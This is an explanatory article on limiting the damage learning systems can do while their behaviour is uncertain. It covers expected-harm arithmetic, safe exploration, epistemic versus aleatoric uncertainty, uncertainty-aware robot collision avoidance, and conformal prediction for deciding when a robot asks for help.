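# Letting learning systems fail cheaply while their uncertainty is high

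## What does it mean for a learning system to fail cheaply?

A learning system is a machine or program that gets its behaviour from data or experience rather than from rules that an engineer wrote out in full. Some finish learning before anyone uses them, while others keep learning as they act. For example, a robot might try a movement, record what happened and adjust its policy, which is the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. Either way, people discover the system's faults by running it, because they can't find them by inspecting its design. The early period is the riskiest, because the system has had little practice and its makers have little evidence of how it behaves.

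Failing cheaply means limiting what a learning system can do while its makers are still uncertain how it will behave, so that its mistakes do little damage. A robot might move slowly, a company might send out ten vehicles instead of ten thousand, or a software agent might be allowed to read files but not delete them. The makers loosen these limits as they gather evidence about how the system behaves. Driving instructors do something similar when they start a learner in an empty car park.

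### Probability, severity and exposure

The expected harm from a period of operation is, roughly, a product of three quantities:

expected harm = exposure × probability of failure × severity

Exposure is how much the system operates, counted in trials, miles, users or vehicles. The probability of failure is the chance that any given trial fails, and severity is how much harm a failure does. The makers can set exposure and severity, at least approximately, by deciding how many units to deploy and how fast they move. They cannot set the probability of failure in the same way, and for a new system they do not know it.

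Suppose nobody can tell whether a new delivery robot will fail on one trip in a thousand or on every second trip. Ten trips at a speed where a failure does 1 unit of harm have an expected harm between 0.01 and 5 units. Ten thousand trips at a speed where a failure does 100 units have an expected harm between 1,000 and 500,000 units. The failure rate is equally uncertain in both cases, but the uncertainty hardly matters in the slow trial. If the robot can fail at most once per trip, ten slow trips can do at most 10 units of harm, however unreliable it is. This limit is exposure (the number of trips) times severity (the harm per failure), so it doesn't depend on the unknown failure rate.

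Car engineers already assess similar quantities separately. Under ISO 26262, the industry's functional-safety standard, they grade a hazard by how severe the injury could be, how much of the time a vehicle is in a situation where the hazard could arise, and how well a typical driver could prevent the injury.

The harm a system does also depends on how long it keeps failing before anyone corrects it. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls a setting low-stakes when the damage possible before retraining is small compared with everything at stake. That damage is ρ × k, where ρ is the largest difference a single decision can make to the expected value of the outcome, and k is the number of decisions made before people can retrain the system on what has happened. If one bad decision does at most 2 units of damage and 500 decisions pass between updates, the system can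 do 1,000 units of damage before anyone changes it.

In such a setting, Christiano wants a system's total shortfall over T decisions, compared with a system that behaves as its overseers intend, to be at most a constant times ρk√T. A hundred times as many decisions would raise that bound only tenfold, so the bound per decision shrinks. The known proof covers only convex training problems, a well-behaved class that excludes neural networks, and Christiano offers a heuristic argument for the remaining cases. Christiano also concedes that a system can be unsafe even when the stakes of each decision are small. If people cannot understand what the system is doing, things can get worse over thousands of steps, each too small to alarm anyone.

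### Safe exploration

The strategy grew out of a research problem called safe exploration. A learning system explores when it takes actions that do not look best on present information in order to find out more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed safe exploration among five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that arises from poor design. Common exploration methods of the time picked actions at random or assumed that untried actions would turn out well. These methods do little harm in a video game, where the worst outcome is a low score, but a robot helicopter that uses them may crash.

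Engineers usually hard-coded an escape, such as a rule that makes a helicopter climb whenever it gets too low. Amodei and colleagues thought this could work when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them beforehand, but was unlikely to work for a system that runs a power grid. Of the alternatives they described, bounded exploration is the closest to failing cheaply. It lets the system act freely within a region where even the worst action does limited harm or someone can recover from it. For example, a quadcopter high above the ground can try odd manoeuvres because a person or a backup controller has time to rescue it.

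Simulation makes failures nearly harmless for part of the learning, since a simulated crash breaks nothing. Amodei and colleagues recommended doing as much exploration there as possible, but they expected that some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because no simulator captures every complex situation. The system still has to learn whatever the simulator got wrong, and people discover those errors in the real world.

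Other researchers forbid failure altogether, even when it does little harm. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) defines a version of the problem in which the system must satisfy a safety constraint at every time step, indefinitely. Every intermediate policy has to be safe, not only the final one. Each policy must also be able to run forever without violating the constraint, so halting an experiment just before something goes wrong is not enough. If the constraint rules out contact with walls, a robot that learns by bumping into them at walking pace violates this requirement.

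The stricter requirement is the right one where a single error is irreparable, but no one can guarantee that a system will meet it without making an additional assumption. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, point out that nearly all theory of sequential decisions assumes that a learner can make up for any error later, which is false of a fatal crash. If we drop that assumption, a system has no obvious way to learn which actions are catastrophic except by trying them. If one of two actions brings unlimited reward and the other unlimited loss, and nothing distinguishes them beforehand, the system can only guess.

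Liaw and Plaut prove a less extreme version. In their model, an agent sees an input and either commits, by running a policy it already has, or abstains. Abstaining gives zero reward and no information, while committing gives a reward of at most 1 that can be arbitrarily negative. The policy works well on familiar inputs, and its reward can fall by at most L for each unit of distance from them.

Suppose the agent faces T inputs, all at distance T from anything familiar, and two worlds are consistent with everything it knows. In one, committing always earns 1, and in the other it loses LT − 1. If the two are equally likely, then compared with the best choice in each world, the first commitment loses (LT − 1)/2 on average, and always abstaining loses T/2 on average. Both losses grow linearly with T, so no method can guarantee that the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

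The proof depends on every input being far from familiar ones. When some inputs are closer, the limit on how fast payoffs can fall also limits the damage, and Liaw and Plaut give a method that learns on those inputs and abstains on the rest. So their result is more an account of what failing cheaply requires than an objection to it. The system needs somewhere to try things where the possible loss is bounded.

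*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) observes that an agent that violates safety constraints may have to go offline and lose the chance to learn, while one that only imitates old behaviour stays safe but does not improve. To address this dilemma, the paper's method starts from an earlier policy with a known safety record and limits how far a new one may depart from it.

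### Uncertainty that data can remove

Loosening limits as evidence comes in makes sense only if evidence can reduce the uncertainty. More data about a situation can reduce epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge, but not aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin toss and a Swahili word. A person about to toss a fair coin might put the chance of heads at one half, and a person who knows no Swahili might do the same for whether "kichwa" means head or tail. A dictionary would end the uncertainty about the word, but nothing comparable exists for the coin.

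In engineering, the two kinds of uncertainty usually occur together. *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis* (Li, Valdebenito and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a structure whose strength averages 50 and whose load averages 20, both varying at random. With standard deviations of 10 and 4, the load exceeds the strength with probability 0.0027. But that figure is right only if the averages are correct. If the average load were 25, the same formula would give about 0.010, almost four times as much. An engineer who has only estimated the averages is therefore uncertain about the failure probability itself, and better measurements would reduce that uncertainty.

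The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on how people set up the problem. Two classes of object may overlap when a system measures only one feature, but separate cleanly once it measures a second. Similarly, a robot that seems to hit glass doors at random may only need another sensor. Hüllermeier and Waegeman conclude that neither kind of uncertainty is absolute, and *JUCAL* (2026) allows that new measurements can shrink supposedly irreducible uncertainty.

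Researchers also disagree about how to define and measure epistemic uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) found that researchers use the term for several different mathematical quantities. They propose starting from the decision someone has to make and the losses that could follow. They define uncertainty as the loss the decision-maker expects even after choosing the best available action, and its reducible part as the amount by which new data would lower that expected loss. This definition is useful here because the practical question about a cautious trial is whether its result would improve the next decision.

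### Two designs with the same chance of failing

Two new designs each have a 10% chance of failing on their first trial. Each trial of the unreliable design has an independent 10% chance of failing. The suspect design has a 10% chance of being faulty and failing every trial, and a 90% chance of being sound and never failing. A company plans to build 1,000 units.

| | Unreliable design | Suspect design |
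|---|---|---|
| Chance that the first trial fails | 10% | 10% |
| Expected failures among 1,000 units | 100 | 100 |
| Chance that the first two trials both fail | 1% | 10% |
| Chance of a second failure after a first | 10% | 100% |
| Chance of failure after one success | 10% | 0% |

Both designs have the same expected number of failures, but the unreliable design will almost certainly produce between 70 and 130, while the suspect design will produce either none or 1,000.

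If the company instead tests one unit and builds the other 999 only if the test succeeds, expected failures for the suspect design drop from 100 to 0.1, because a faulty design now destroys only one unit. For the unreliable design, they drop only to about 90, because there is a one-in-ten chance that the test fails and the company builds nothing more. Each unit it does build is as likely to fail as before. The trial protects against the suspect design's uncertainty, which is epistemic. With the unreliable design, the company has to make each failure less harmful, run fewer units or improve the design.

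*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) makes the same point with a drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. An ordinary neural network might give each label a probability of one half, either because people split evenly or because the network has had too little training to tell. Only a joint prediction, the probability of two labels taken together, can distinguish these cases. If people split evenly, one person's answer doesn't help predict the next person's, but if the network merely lacks data, the first answer determines the next. Osband and colleagues prove that a system can predict single cases well and still make decisions no better than random guessing.

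Vehicles in a fleet that run the same software share its faults. If engineers treat failures linked by a shared unknown as independent, they will badly underestimate the chance that everything fails together. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009) warned structural engineers in *Aleatory or epistemic?* that epistemic uncertainty can introduce such dependence, which analysts may miss if they mislabel the uncertainty.

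Real faults are rarely as easy to detect as the one in the suspect design. If the faulty version failed on only one trial in a thousand, a hundred clean trials would lower the probability of a fault from 10% to about 9.1%. Working out how much trouble-free operation justifies wider use is harder and requires a separate calculation.

Some definitions of epistemic uncertainty also handle the suspect design poorly. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a learner that has narrowed the possibilities to two models, which are both certain and contradict each other. Measures based on disagreement between models put epistemic uncertainty at its maximum in this case, while measures based on how many models remain put it near zero. The disagreement measures are more useful for deciding whether to run a trial, because one observation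 would show which model is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Many schemes for loosening limits rely on a gate, a rule that permits, limits or blocks an action based on a measure of confidence or evidence. A confidence score can be good or bad in two separate ways.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the cases to which a calibrated system gives an 80% chance of success, about 80% succeed. Discrimination is how well a score ranks the cases that will fail above the cases that will succeed, whatever its absolute values. Statisticians often measure it with the C-statistic. *Meta-analysis of prediction model performance across multiple studies* defines this as how often a case with the outcome of interest got a higher predicted probability than a case without it, across all possible pairs of such cases. A value of 1 means perfect ranking,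 and 0.5 means ranking no better than chance.

Either property can exist without the other. A robot that reports 90% confidence before every success and 80% before every failure ranks its attempts perfectly, yet none of its attempts at 80% succeed. If a second robot reports 80% before every attempt and succeeds on 80% of them, it is calibrated, but its score is useless for picking out the attempts that will fail. Medical risk scores can have the same problem. Van Calster and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, note that an algorithm can discriminate well while its risk estimates are too high for every patient. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (2026), a review of risk scores in heart surgery, adds that such an algorithm will mislead anyone whose decision depends on the absolute risk.

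Whether a gate needs calibrated probabilities or only a correct ranking of cases by confidence depends on its rule. A gate that sends the least confident tenth of cases to a person needs only the ranking, while one that allows an action when the estimated chance of failure is below 1% needs that estimate to be accurate. Even perfect calibration doesn't show whether a trial is worth running, because 10% is a calibrated estimate for both the unreliable design and the suspect design.

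### What happens when the limits loosen

A small calculation shows what a gate does to severity over time. Let s be the scale at which a system operates, and let a failure at scale s do s² units of harm. The square is a natural choice for moving machines. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, made the cost of a collision grow with the square of speed for a robot that learns from gentle collisions. Suppose the rule is that expected harm per trial may not exceed 0.5. If m is the mean estimate of the failure probability, the largest scale that the rule permits satisfies

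m × s² = 0.5, so s = √(0.5 / m)

Suppose that before any trials, every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely. This uniform prior has a mean of 1/2, so s = 1 and a failure does 1 unit of harm. Eight trials then pass without a failure. Bayes' rule weights each possible failure probability p by (1 − p)⁸, the chance of eight trials without a failure given p, and the mean falls to 1/10. The permitted scale s rises to √5, about 2.24, and a failure now does 5 units of harm.

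Expected harm per trial has not fallen. It was 1/2 × 1 at the start and is now 1/10 × 5, because the rule raises the scale as fast as the mean probability of failure falls. After 98 clean trials, the mean is 1/100 and a failure does 50 units of harm. If the ninth trial fails, the mean rises to 2/11 and the permitted scale drops to 2.75, but that failure has already done five times the harm it would have done on the first trial.

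The calculation works only because the uncertainty was epistemic. If the makers had known from the start that the failure probability was exactly 1/2, eight clean trials would have been luck, with a 1 in 256 chance of happening, and the scale should have stayed at 1. Hüllermeier and Waegeman use a coin to show how easy it is to confuse the two cases, since complete ignorance about the coin's bias and certainty that it is fair both give a probability of one half for heads.

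The mean is also a fairly optimistic summary of the evidence from eight trials. On the same assumptions, there is a 5% chance that the true failure probability exceeds 0.28. At 0.28, the expected harm per trial is 1.4, nearly three times the limit the rule was meant to set.

### Conditions for the strategy

The strategy works only if the setting actually makes failures less severe, small failures are informative about large ones, and people can trust the measure of uncertainty. Later sections cover whether these conditions hold for robots, cars and AI agents.

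Severity depends on the worst the system can do within its limits, not on what it usually does. Capping an agent's spending at £20 a day limits one kind of harm, while giving it full access to a bank account and telling it to be careful sets no limit. Amodei and colleagues also mention states that a system cannot get out of, and even a slow or small mistake is not cheap if it leads into one.

Small failures are evidence about large ones only if their causes are similar. The scaling example took eight clean trials at scale 1 as evidence about scale 2.24, which assumes that the failure probability stays the same as the scale rises. Slow trials with a robot can reveal that it bumps into glass doors, a fault that would matter at any speed, but they are no evidence about skidding, which happens only at high speed. If new causes of failure appear at larger scales, a clean record at a small scale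 may be used to justify an increase even though it provides no evidence about those causes.

The measure of uncertainty has to stay reliable in unfamiliar situations, where a cautious rule is most needed and where machine learning has often been weakest. Amodei and colleagues describe speech recognisers trained on clean recordings that did very poorly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their wrong answers. A rule that used those confidence scores to decide when to loosen the system's limits would have loosened them just when the system was failing.

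## How can a robot learn from collisions without being wrecked by them?

A robot that learns to avoid obstacles from its own experience has to hit some of them, because it needs examples of the images and movements that come before a crash. At full speed, it may not survive enough crashes to learn. Kahn and colleagues designed a method for keeping those crashes slow. The robot estimates how likely each possible movement is to end in a collision and how reliable that estimate is, and it slows down where the estimate is unreliable. It speeds up as it collects data and the estimates improve. The researchers tested the method on a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors), a real quadrotor and a radio-controlled car.

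### Predicting collisions

At each step, the robot has a camera image and a fixed menu of movements. The drones could choose among 190 straight flights at different angles and speeds, and the car among 49 curves. A neural network takes the image together with one planned movement and outputs a number f. The logistic function

L(f) = 1 / (1 + e^(−f))

converts f into the probability that the robot will hit something in the next one to two seconds. An output of 0 means a probability of one half, a large negative output means a probability near 0, and a large positive output means one near 1. The training data come from the robot's own runs, which record whether a collision followed each image and movement.

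A single network will output a number for any image, however unfamiliar, and engineers can't tell from that number whether the training data support it. They can train the network to output a variance as well, but Kahn and colleagues argue that this variance captures only aleatoric uncertainty, the noise in the data. They combined two techniques to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited training data.

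Bootstrapping imitates what would happen if the robot had collected slightly different data. Given 1,000 examples, for instance, it draws 1,000 at random with replacement, so some examples appear several times and about 37% do not appear at all. It repeats this to make several datasets and trains a separate network on each. The networks' outputs are similar where the robot has plenty of data, because they all learned from similar examples, and tend to differ where data are scarce. More networks give a better estimate of uncertainty but take more computing time. Kahn and colleagues used 50 in simulation and only 5 on the real robots, which had to choose their movements in real time.

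Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units. Engineers normally use it only during training, to stop the network from depending too heavily on particular units. Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown that leaving it on afterwards gives a measure of uncertainty. When the same input goes through the network several times, different units are off each time, so the outputs vary as if they came from several related networks. This takes little compute but tends to understate the uncertainty, so Kahn and colleagues applied dropout to each of the bootstrapped networks and took the mean and standard deviation of all the outputs.

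Ensembles of this kind are still in use. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (Römer, Seeliger and colleagues, 2026) uses disagreement across a small ensemble to detect failures in large models that control robots across many tasks. A later section considers whether such estimates are reliable in general.

### From uncertainty to speed

The robot combines the mean and the standard deviation into one cautious number:

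risk-averse estimate = L(mean + λ × standard deviation)

The designers choose λ. When λ is zero, the robot ignores uncertainty, and larger values make it treat uncertain movements as more dangerous. The planner multiplies the estimate by a collision penalty that grows with the square of speed, adds a penalty for falling short of the task, and picks the movement with the lowest total. The robot carries out only the first step of that movement, then takes a new image and chooses again. After each batch of runs, the system adds the new data to the old and retrains the networks.

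Suppose a drone is trying to fly at 1.6 m/s, the networks' mean output is −2 and λ is 1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the cost of missing the target be the squared difference in speed, let the collision weight be 5, and let the risk-averse estimate P be the same at every speed. The total cost at speed v is then

(v − 1.6)² + 5 × P × v²

which is lowest at v = 1.6 / (1 + 5P).

| Standard deviation of the outputs | Risk-averse estimate P | Chosen speed (m/s) | Speed squared |
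|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.21 |

The mean output is the same in every row. The drone slows from 1.00 to 0.46 m/s only because the networks disagree more, and a crash at the lower speed has about a fifth of the energy. Even if P were 1, the drone in this example would slow to about 0.27 m/s rather than stop. This helps it learn, because a robot that stopped whenever it was uncertain would collect no data about the places where it most needs them.

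Kahn and colleagues take the standard deviation of the raw outputs, before applying the logistic function, because the function is almost flat at both ends and hides large differences there. Suppose two networks output −11 and −5, so the mean is −8 and the standard deviation is 3. With λ at 2, the risk-averse estimate is L(−2), or about 0.12. If the system converted the outputs to probabilities first, it would get about 0.00002 and 0.0067. The mean plus two standard deviations would then be only 0.01, and the robot would hardly slow down despite the large difference between the raw outputs.

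### What the experiments found

The simulated drone had to fly forward at 0.5 m/s past a single cylindrical obstacle, using greyscale images of 16 by 16 pixels. Kahn and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds, training the drone for 20 rounds of 20 flights. When the drone ignored uncertainty, it got close to the target speed but crashed at high speed during training. With λ above zero, it crashed at lower speeds but learned more slowly, and at large values of λ it never reached the best performance.

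The drone might have been safer just because it flew more slowly everywhere, since adding any positive number to the collision estimate increases the penalty on speed. To check this, Kahn and colleagues replaced the uncertainty term with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made the drone no safer and worsened its performance. A constant of 100 made it much safer, but performance fell sharply, as expected when so large a constant puts the estimate close to 1 for almost any movement. The uncertainty term improved safety with a smaller loss of performance, so it must have done more than slow the drone everywhere.

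Raising the weight on collisions while ignoring uncertainty did not reduce crashes either, likely because when a network wrongly predicts a near-zero chance of collision, multiplying that chance by a larger weight changes little.

The results from the real robots are weaker evidence. The real drone had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 m/s. It started with six demonstrations by a human pilot, two of which were crashes, and then had five rounds of training. Over five repetitions, it had substantially fewer collisions with λ at 2 than when uncertainty was ignored, especially at higher speeds, but it took longer to approach the target speed and its final performance was suboptimal. The pilot took over whenever a crash was imminent, and the system recorded each takeover as a collision. Many of the recorded collisions therefore involved no impact, and the drone survived partly because the pilot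 intervened.

The car, a one-tenth-scale model, did crash at full speed. It had a target speed of 1.2 m/s and switches on the front to register impacts, and each experiment took about 15 minutes of driving. With the uncertainty term weighted at λ = 1, the car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s than without the term, at comparable driving speeds. Both versions ended up completing nearly 70% of their runs without a collision. Kahn and colleagues ran each version only twice, so the 13% difference could easily be due to chance. They reported the comparison with a constant penalty only for the simulated drone.

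Kahn and colleagues say the method depends heavily on the accuracy of its uncertainty estimates. Overly optimistic estimates let the robot go fast where it shouldn't, which may cause serious crashes, while overly pessimistic ones keep it too cautious to ever learn to do the task well. They suggest this as one reason for the real drone's disappointing final performance. Another is that the planner always takes the movement that looks best and never tries one in order to learn from it, so it can get stuck with a mediocre strategy.

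*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) describes a newer method that has the same trade-off. The method penalises a system for uncertainty in its model of the world. A larger penalty kept the system within its safety constraint more reliably but reduced its performance. The paper also reports a trial in which a real race car collected 25,000 steps of data in roughly ten minutes of driving.

### What slow crashes can teach

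Slow crashes can't reveal faults that appear only at high speed, such as skidding. Even a familiar wall is harder to avoid at high speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. A robot that brakes at 4 m/s² needs v²/8 metres to stop from v m/s, which is under 3 centimetres at 0.46 m/s, 32 centimetres at 1.6 m/s and more than 6 metres at 7 m/s. In *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadrotor using a policy trained beforehand averaged 7 m/s while avoiding obstacles over more than 35 metres.

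Kahn and colleagues' networks take the planned speed as an input, so their predictions for a fast movement in a familiar place could in principle differ, which would keep the robot slow. But they may not differ, because networks trained on similar data from slow movements may all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion*, Singh, Aluckal and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea on a four-legged robot. They combined three networks with dropout to predict where the robot's feet would land, and trained them in simulation on flat ground at a constant speed. Ground that is safe at a slow walk may be unsafe at a faster one, so they also used the commanded speed to estimate uncertainty. The estimated uncertainty rose on unfamiliar terrain and at unfamiliar speeds.

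In simulation, the stretches the method flagged as unfamiliar had larger foothold errors than the rest in all nine comparisons. On the real robot, the flagged stretches had larger errors in only three of nine comparisons and smaller errors in four. The measure responds to speed, but these results give little reason to let it set a real robot's speed unaided.

Another solution is to raise the speed in small steps and check each one. *SALON* (Sivaprakasam, Triest et al., 2024) did this with a full-size all-terrain vehicle that learned as it drove. The vehicle recorded how rough the ride was on different kinds of ground at different speeds, and it used these records to predict a speed limit for the ground ahead, with a variance. The system was unlikely to predict a high safe speed if it had never driven fast. So it raised the limit slightly when the vehicle was close to the limit and the ride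 was much smoother than the user allowed, and lowered it when the ride was too rough.

This works because roughness mostly increased steadily with the vehicle's speed, so a slightly rough ride warned of a very rough one. Trees give no such warning, and the vehicle could learn only about ground it could drive on, so a person had to mark a tree once in an image. The system then treated everything similar as dangerous.

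Over five laps of a test course, the safety driver intervened three times when SALON used a strict roughness limit and four times when it used a looser one, with two interventions on the first lap in each case. Three simpler systems needed between 19 and 23 interventions. A fourth system, trained in advance on far more data, needed four and averaged about 4.8 m/s, compared with 3.6 and 4.4 m/s for the two versions of SALON. The main advantage of learning on the spot was therefore that it needed much less data.

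Some researchers avoid damaging robots by letting the crashes happen in simulation. Simulated training runs usually end at the first collision, but Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, let the robot continue after a small number of collisions. It reached target success rates with less experience, probably because it got more practice in the tight spots where it had collided. The resulting policies also worked on real robots in cluttered surroundings.

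*DevGRU* (2026) reuses collisions more deliberately. It trained a navigation policy on collision-free data, reproduced the collisions that policy caused, and trained a second policy on the old data plus about 10,000 collision samples with corrected targets. The second policy was more robust. In both projects, the robot learned from the situation around the collision, and a violent impact would have taught it nothing more.

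### When slowing down is not the safe choice

The speed-dependent penalty is based on the assumption that a slower robot is safer. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) extended the method to moving pedestrians and rejected that assumption, because a vehicle that slows or stops on a highway may cause a crash. Lütjens, Everett and How removed speed from the uncertainty penalty, and their robot steered away from uncertain regions instead of slowing down. Their work was all in simulation.

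When Lütjens and colleagues added noise to the robot's sensors or hid the pedestrian's position or velocity, the robot had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty. When they deleted a random 20% of its observations, the two robots did about equally well. In another test, a robot trained around pedestrians who cooperated in avoiding it met uncooperative ones, and its uncertainty did not rise significantly. They suggest that the behaviour may not have been new to the networks, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when they are far away, or that dropout may have underestimated the uncertainty. In either case, the robot had no signal to be more careful around people who would not make room for it.

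They also tried to keep the robot from getting stuck with a mediocre strategy by rewarding uncertain actions early in training and gradually turning the reward into a penalty. In a difficult layout, a robot with a constant penalty ended 80% of its runs in a collision, while the one with the changing penalty found a better strategy. But this schedule encourages the robot to take the most risks when it knows the least, which is acceptable only because simulated crashes do no damage. On a real robot, it would make damaging collisions more likely early in training.

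Stopping is also difficult for a robot that can fall over. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) tested a learned stopping routine for humanoid robots on unfamiliar motions. The routine succeeded 96.4% of the time and could recover from most low-speed states, but stopping became hard at around 2 to 3 m/s. The paper therefore proposes that the robot estimate whether a stop will succeed before attempting one. An emergency stop that works well at the starting speed of a cautious trial may no longer work once the speed limit has been raised.

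In *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control*, Gibson, Vlahov and colleagues (2026) built a planner for a full-size off-road vehicle that accounts for the time it needs to stop. A model trained on earlier driving predicts the vehicle's path and a region around it where the vehicle might end up. The planner looks five seconds ahead, which is longer than the vehicle takes to stop from its top speed, and tries to keep both the path and the region on ground known to be safe. The region fits through a narrow gap only at low speed, so the vehicle slows down there. It drives fast in an open field, where even a large region stays on safe ground.

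Doubling the scale of the predicted uncertainty cut the vehicle's average speed from 10.75 to 9.5 m/s on a trail of about 1.9 km, and from 11 to 10.3 m/s on a second trail of about 1 km. These were single runs, and they show that designers can adjust the vehicle's caution with one number, but they don't measure how much safety this adds. Better evidence for safety is that earlier versions without this planning rolled into a ditch at a narrow gap, while the new system slowed down and got through a similarly tight passage.

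Gibson and colleagues acknowledge that this model's uncertainty is essentially aleatoric. It describes how much the vehicle's motion varies on the kinds of ground in its training data, not how unfamiliar a place is. The model failed to predict a slide in mud because it does not use the appearance of the ground. The vehicle's caution about the unknown came mostly from a fixed rule that treats ground the sensors cannot make out as impassable. The rule matters because hitting ditches too fast was the main cause of serious damage during the project, and a ditch often appears only as a gap in the sensor data.

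### Limiting force

Robot arms often have to touch things, so their designers need to limit force as well as speed. Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, trained an arm to polish a curved, 3D-printed part. A conventional controller and a learned one each proposed a movement and a stiffness, meaning how strongly the arm resists being pushed off its path. The system blended the two:

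command = (1 − w) × conventional + w × learned

Several networks predicted how well an action would turn out. When their predictions differed widely, the weight w was small and the conventional controller mostly determined the robot's actions.

In simulation, an ordinary learner without safety limits mastered the task but failed in more than 6,000 runs. The same learner made little progress when safety limits were enforced and each violation ended the run. The blended system did slightly better than the unrestricted learner and failed only 56 times. On the real arm, this system polished well after eight hours of training and five failures.

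The learned controller never gained full control of the real arm, though. Its weight stayed around 0.2, whereas in simulation it rose to 1. Whenever the system learned to use a higher weight, performance dropped and then recovered, which suggests that each increase put the learned controller in situations it could not yet handle. Cramer and colleagues conclude that a small correction to the conventional controller was enough for this task. They did not test a fixed weight of 0.2 on the real arm, so the five failures don't show how much of the safety came from measuring uncertainty and how much from keeping the learned controller's weight low.

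*Generative Action-Chunk Sampling for Adaptive Stiffness Control in Physical Human–Robot Collaboration* (Otake, Hartmann and colleagues, 2026) has a similar gap. Its robot arm helps a person carry a light box in one of four directions. The arm generates ten possible continuations of its movement and becomes softer when they differ, so that the person can push it the right way. Once the continuations are similar, it stiffens and helps. The arm succeeded in 57 of 60 trials, compared with 50 of 60 for the same policy with a fixed medium stiffness.

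The first author was the only human partner in both the demonstrations and the tests. Otake and colleagues concede that some of the gain may come from access to a wider range of stiffness rather than from adapting it, and they did not test an arm that was always soft. They say their signal does not measure epistemic uncertainty. The arm's possible movements differ because the person has not yet shown which way to go, and more training data would not settle that. Softening the arm still helps because it makes a wrong guess less harmful, whatever the cause of the uncertainty. But the signal would be a poor guide to whether the arm is in a new situation.

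Engineers can also reduce the force of collisions mechanically, without estimating uncertainty. *A Soft Wrist with Anisotropic and Selectable Stiffness for Robust Robot Learning* (2026) describes a robot wrist with two leaf springs that give way on contact. One reason for the design is that half-trained policies can issue commands that damage a rigid robot and its surroundings. The springs absorb some of an impact even when the policy is wrong and its estimated uncertainty is low.

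## When should a system ask for help instead of acting?

The robots in the previous section slowed down or softened when they were uncertain, but they still acted. A system can also defer, by handing the decision to a person or a safe fallback. Deferral takes someone's time and delays the task, so a system that asks about everything is of little use.

### Comparing the cost of an error with the cost of asking

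Let p be the probability that an action is wrong, C the cost of an error and D the cost of a deferral. Acting has an expected cost of p × C, so the system should act when

p × C < D, which is the same as p < D / C

If an error is 20 times as bad as a deferral, the system should act only when the probability of error, p, is below 5%. If harm grows with the square of speed, as in Kahn and colleagues' collision penalty, halving the speed makes an error only five times as bad as a deferral, and the limit rises to 20%. Limiting the severity of errors can therefore partly replace asking for help, and vice versa.

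Moving at half speed also wastes time. If that loss is equivalent to 0.2 deferrals, the expected losses, measured in deferrals, are as follows.

| Probability of error | Act at full speed | Act at half speed | Ask | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1 | Full speed |
| 10% | 2.00 | 0.70 | 1 | Half speed |
| 30% | 6.00 | 1.70 | 1 | Ask |

Full speed is cheapest below about 1.3%, half speed between there and 16%, and asking above 16%.

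The rule also has to account for wrong answers from the person. If the person is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from deferring is D + 0.02C, and the limit in the first example rises from 5% to 7%. D also has to include any danger in waiting for an answer, such as the danger of stopping on a highway.

To apply the rule, the system needs a calibrated probability of error for the current case, but language models often give high probabilities to wrong answers. Conformal prediction can provide a guarantee from uncalibrated scores, although the guarantee is weaker than the rule requires.

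### How conformal prediction sets the cut-off

In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied conformal prediction to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. They called their method KnowNo. In one example, a person tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

Given the instruction and a description of the scene, a language model generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The system adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter is that option's score. The system compares letters rather than whole sentences because longer sentences tend to get lower probabilities regardless of their meaning.

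The cut-off comes from 400 calibration cases in which people have marked the correct option. For each case, the system subtracts the correct option's score from 1. The result, called a nonconformity score, is high when the model gave the right answer little credit. The system sorts the 400 results from smallest to largest. If the user permits an error rate of 15%, the position of the cut-off is

(400 + 1) × 0.85 = 340.85, rounded up to 341

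Suppose the 341st smallest result is 0.9. In a new case, the system keeps every option that scores at least 1 − 0.9 = 0.1. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal bowl 0.4, the system keeps both and the robot asks which one the person means. If the plastic bowl scores 0.95 and nothing else reaches 0.1, the robot acts.

This works because the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, so its unseen nonconformity score is equally likely to fall in any of the 401 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls in one of the first 341, which keeps the correct option, is 341/401, or 85.04%. A cutoff at the 340th place would give only 84.8%. The argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate.

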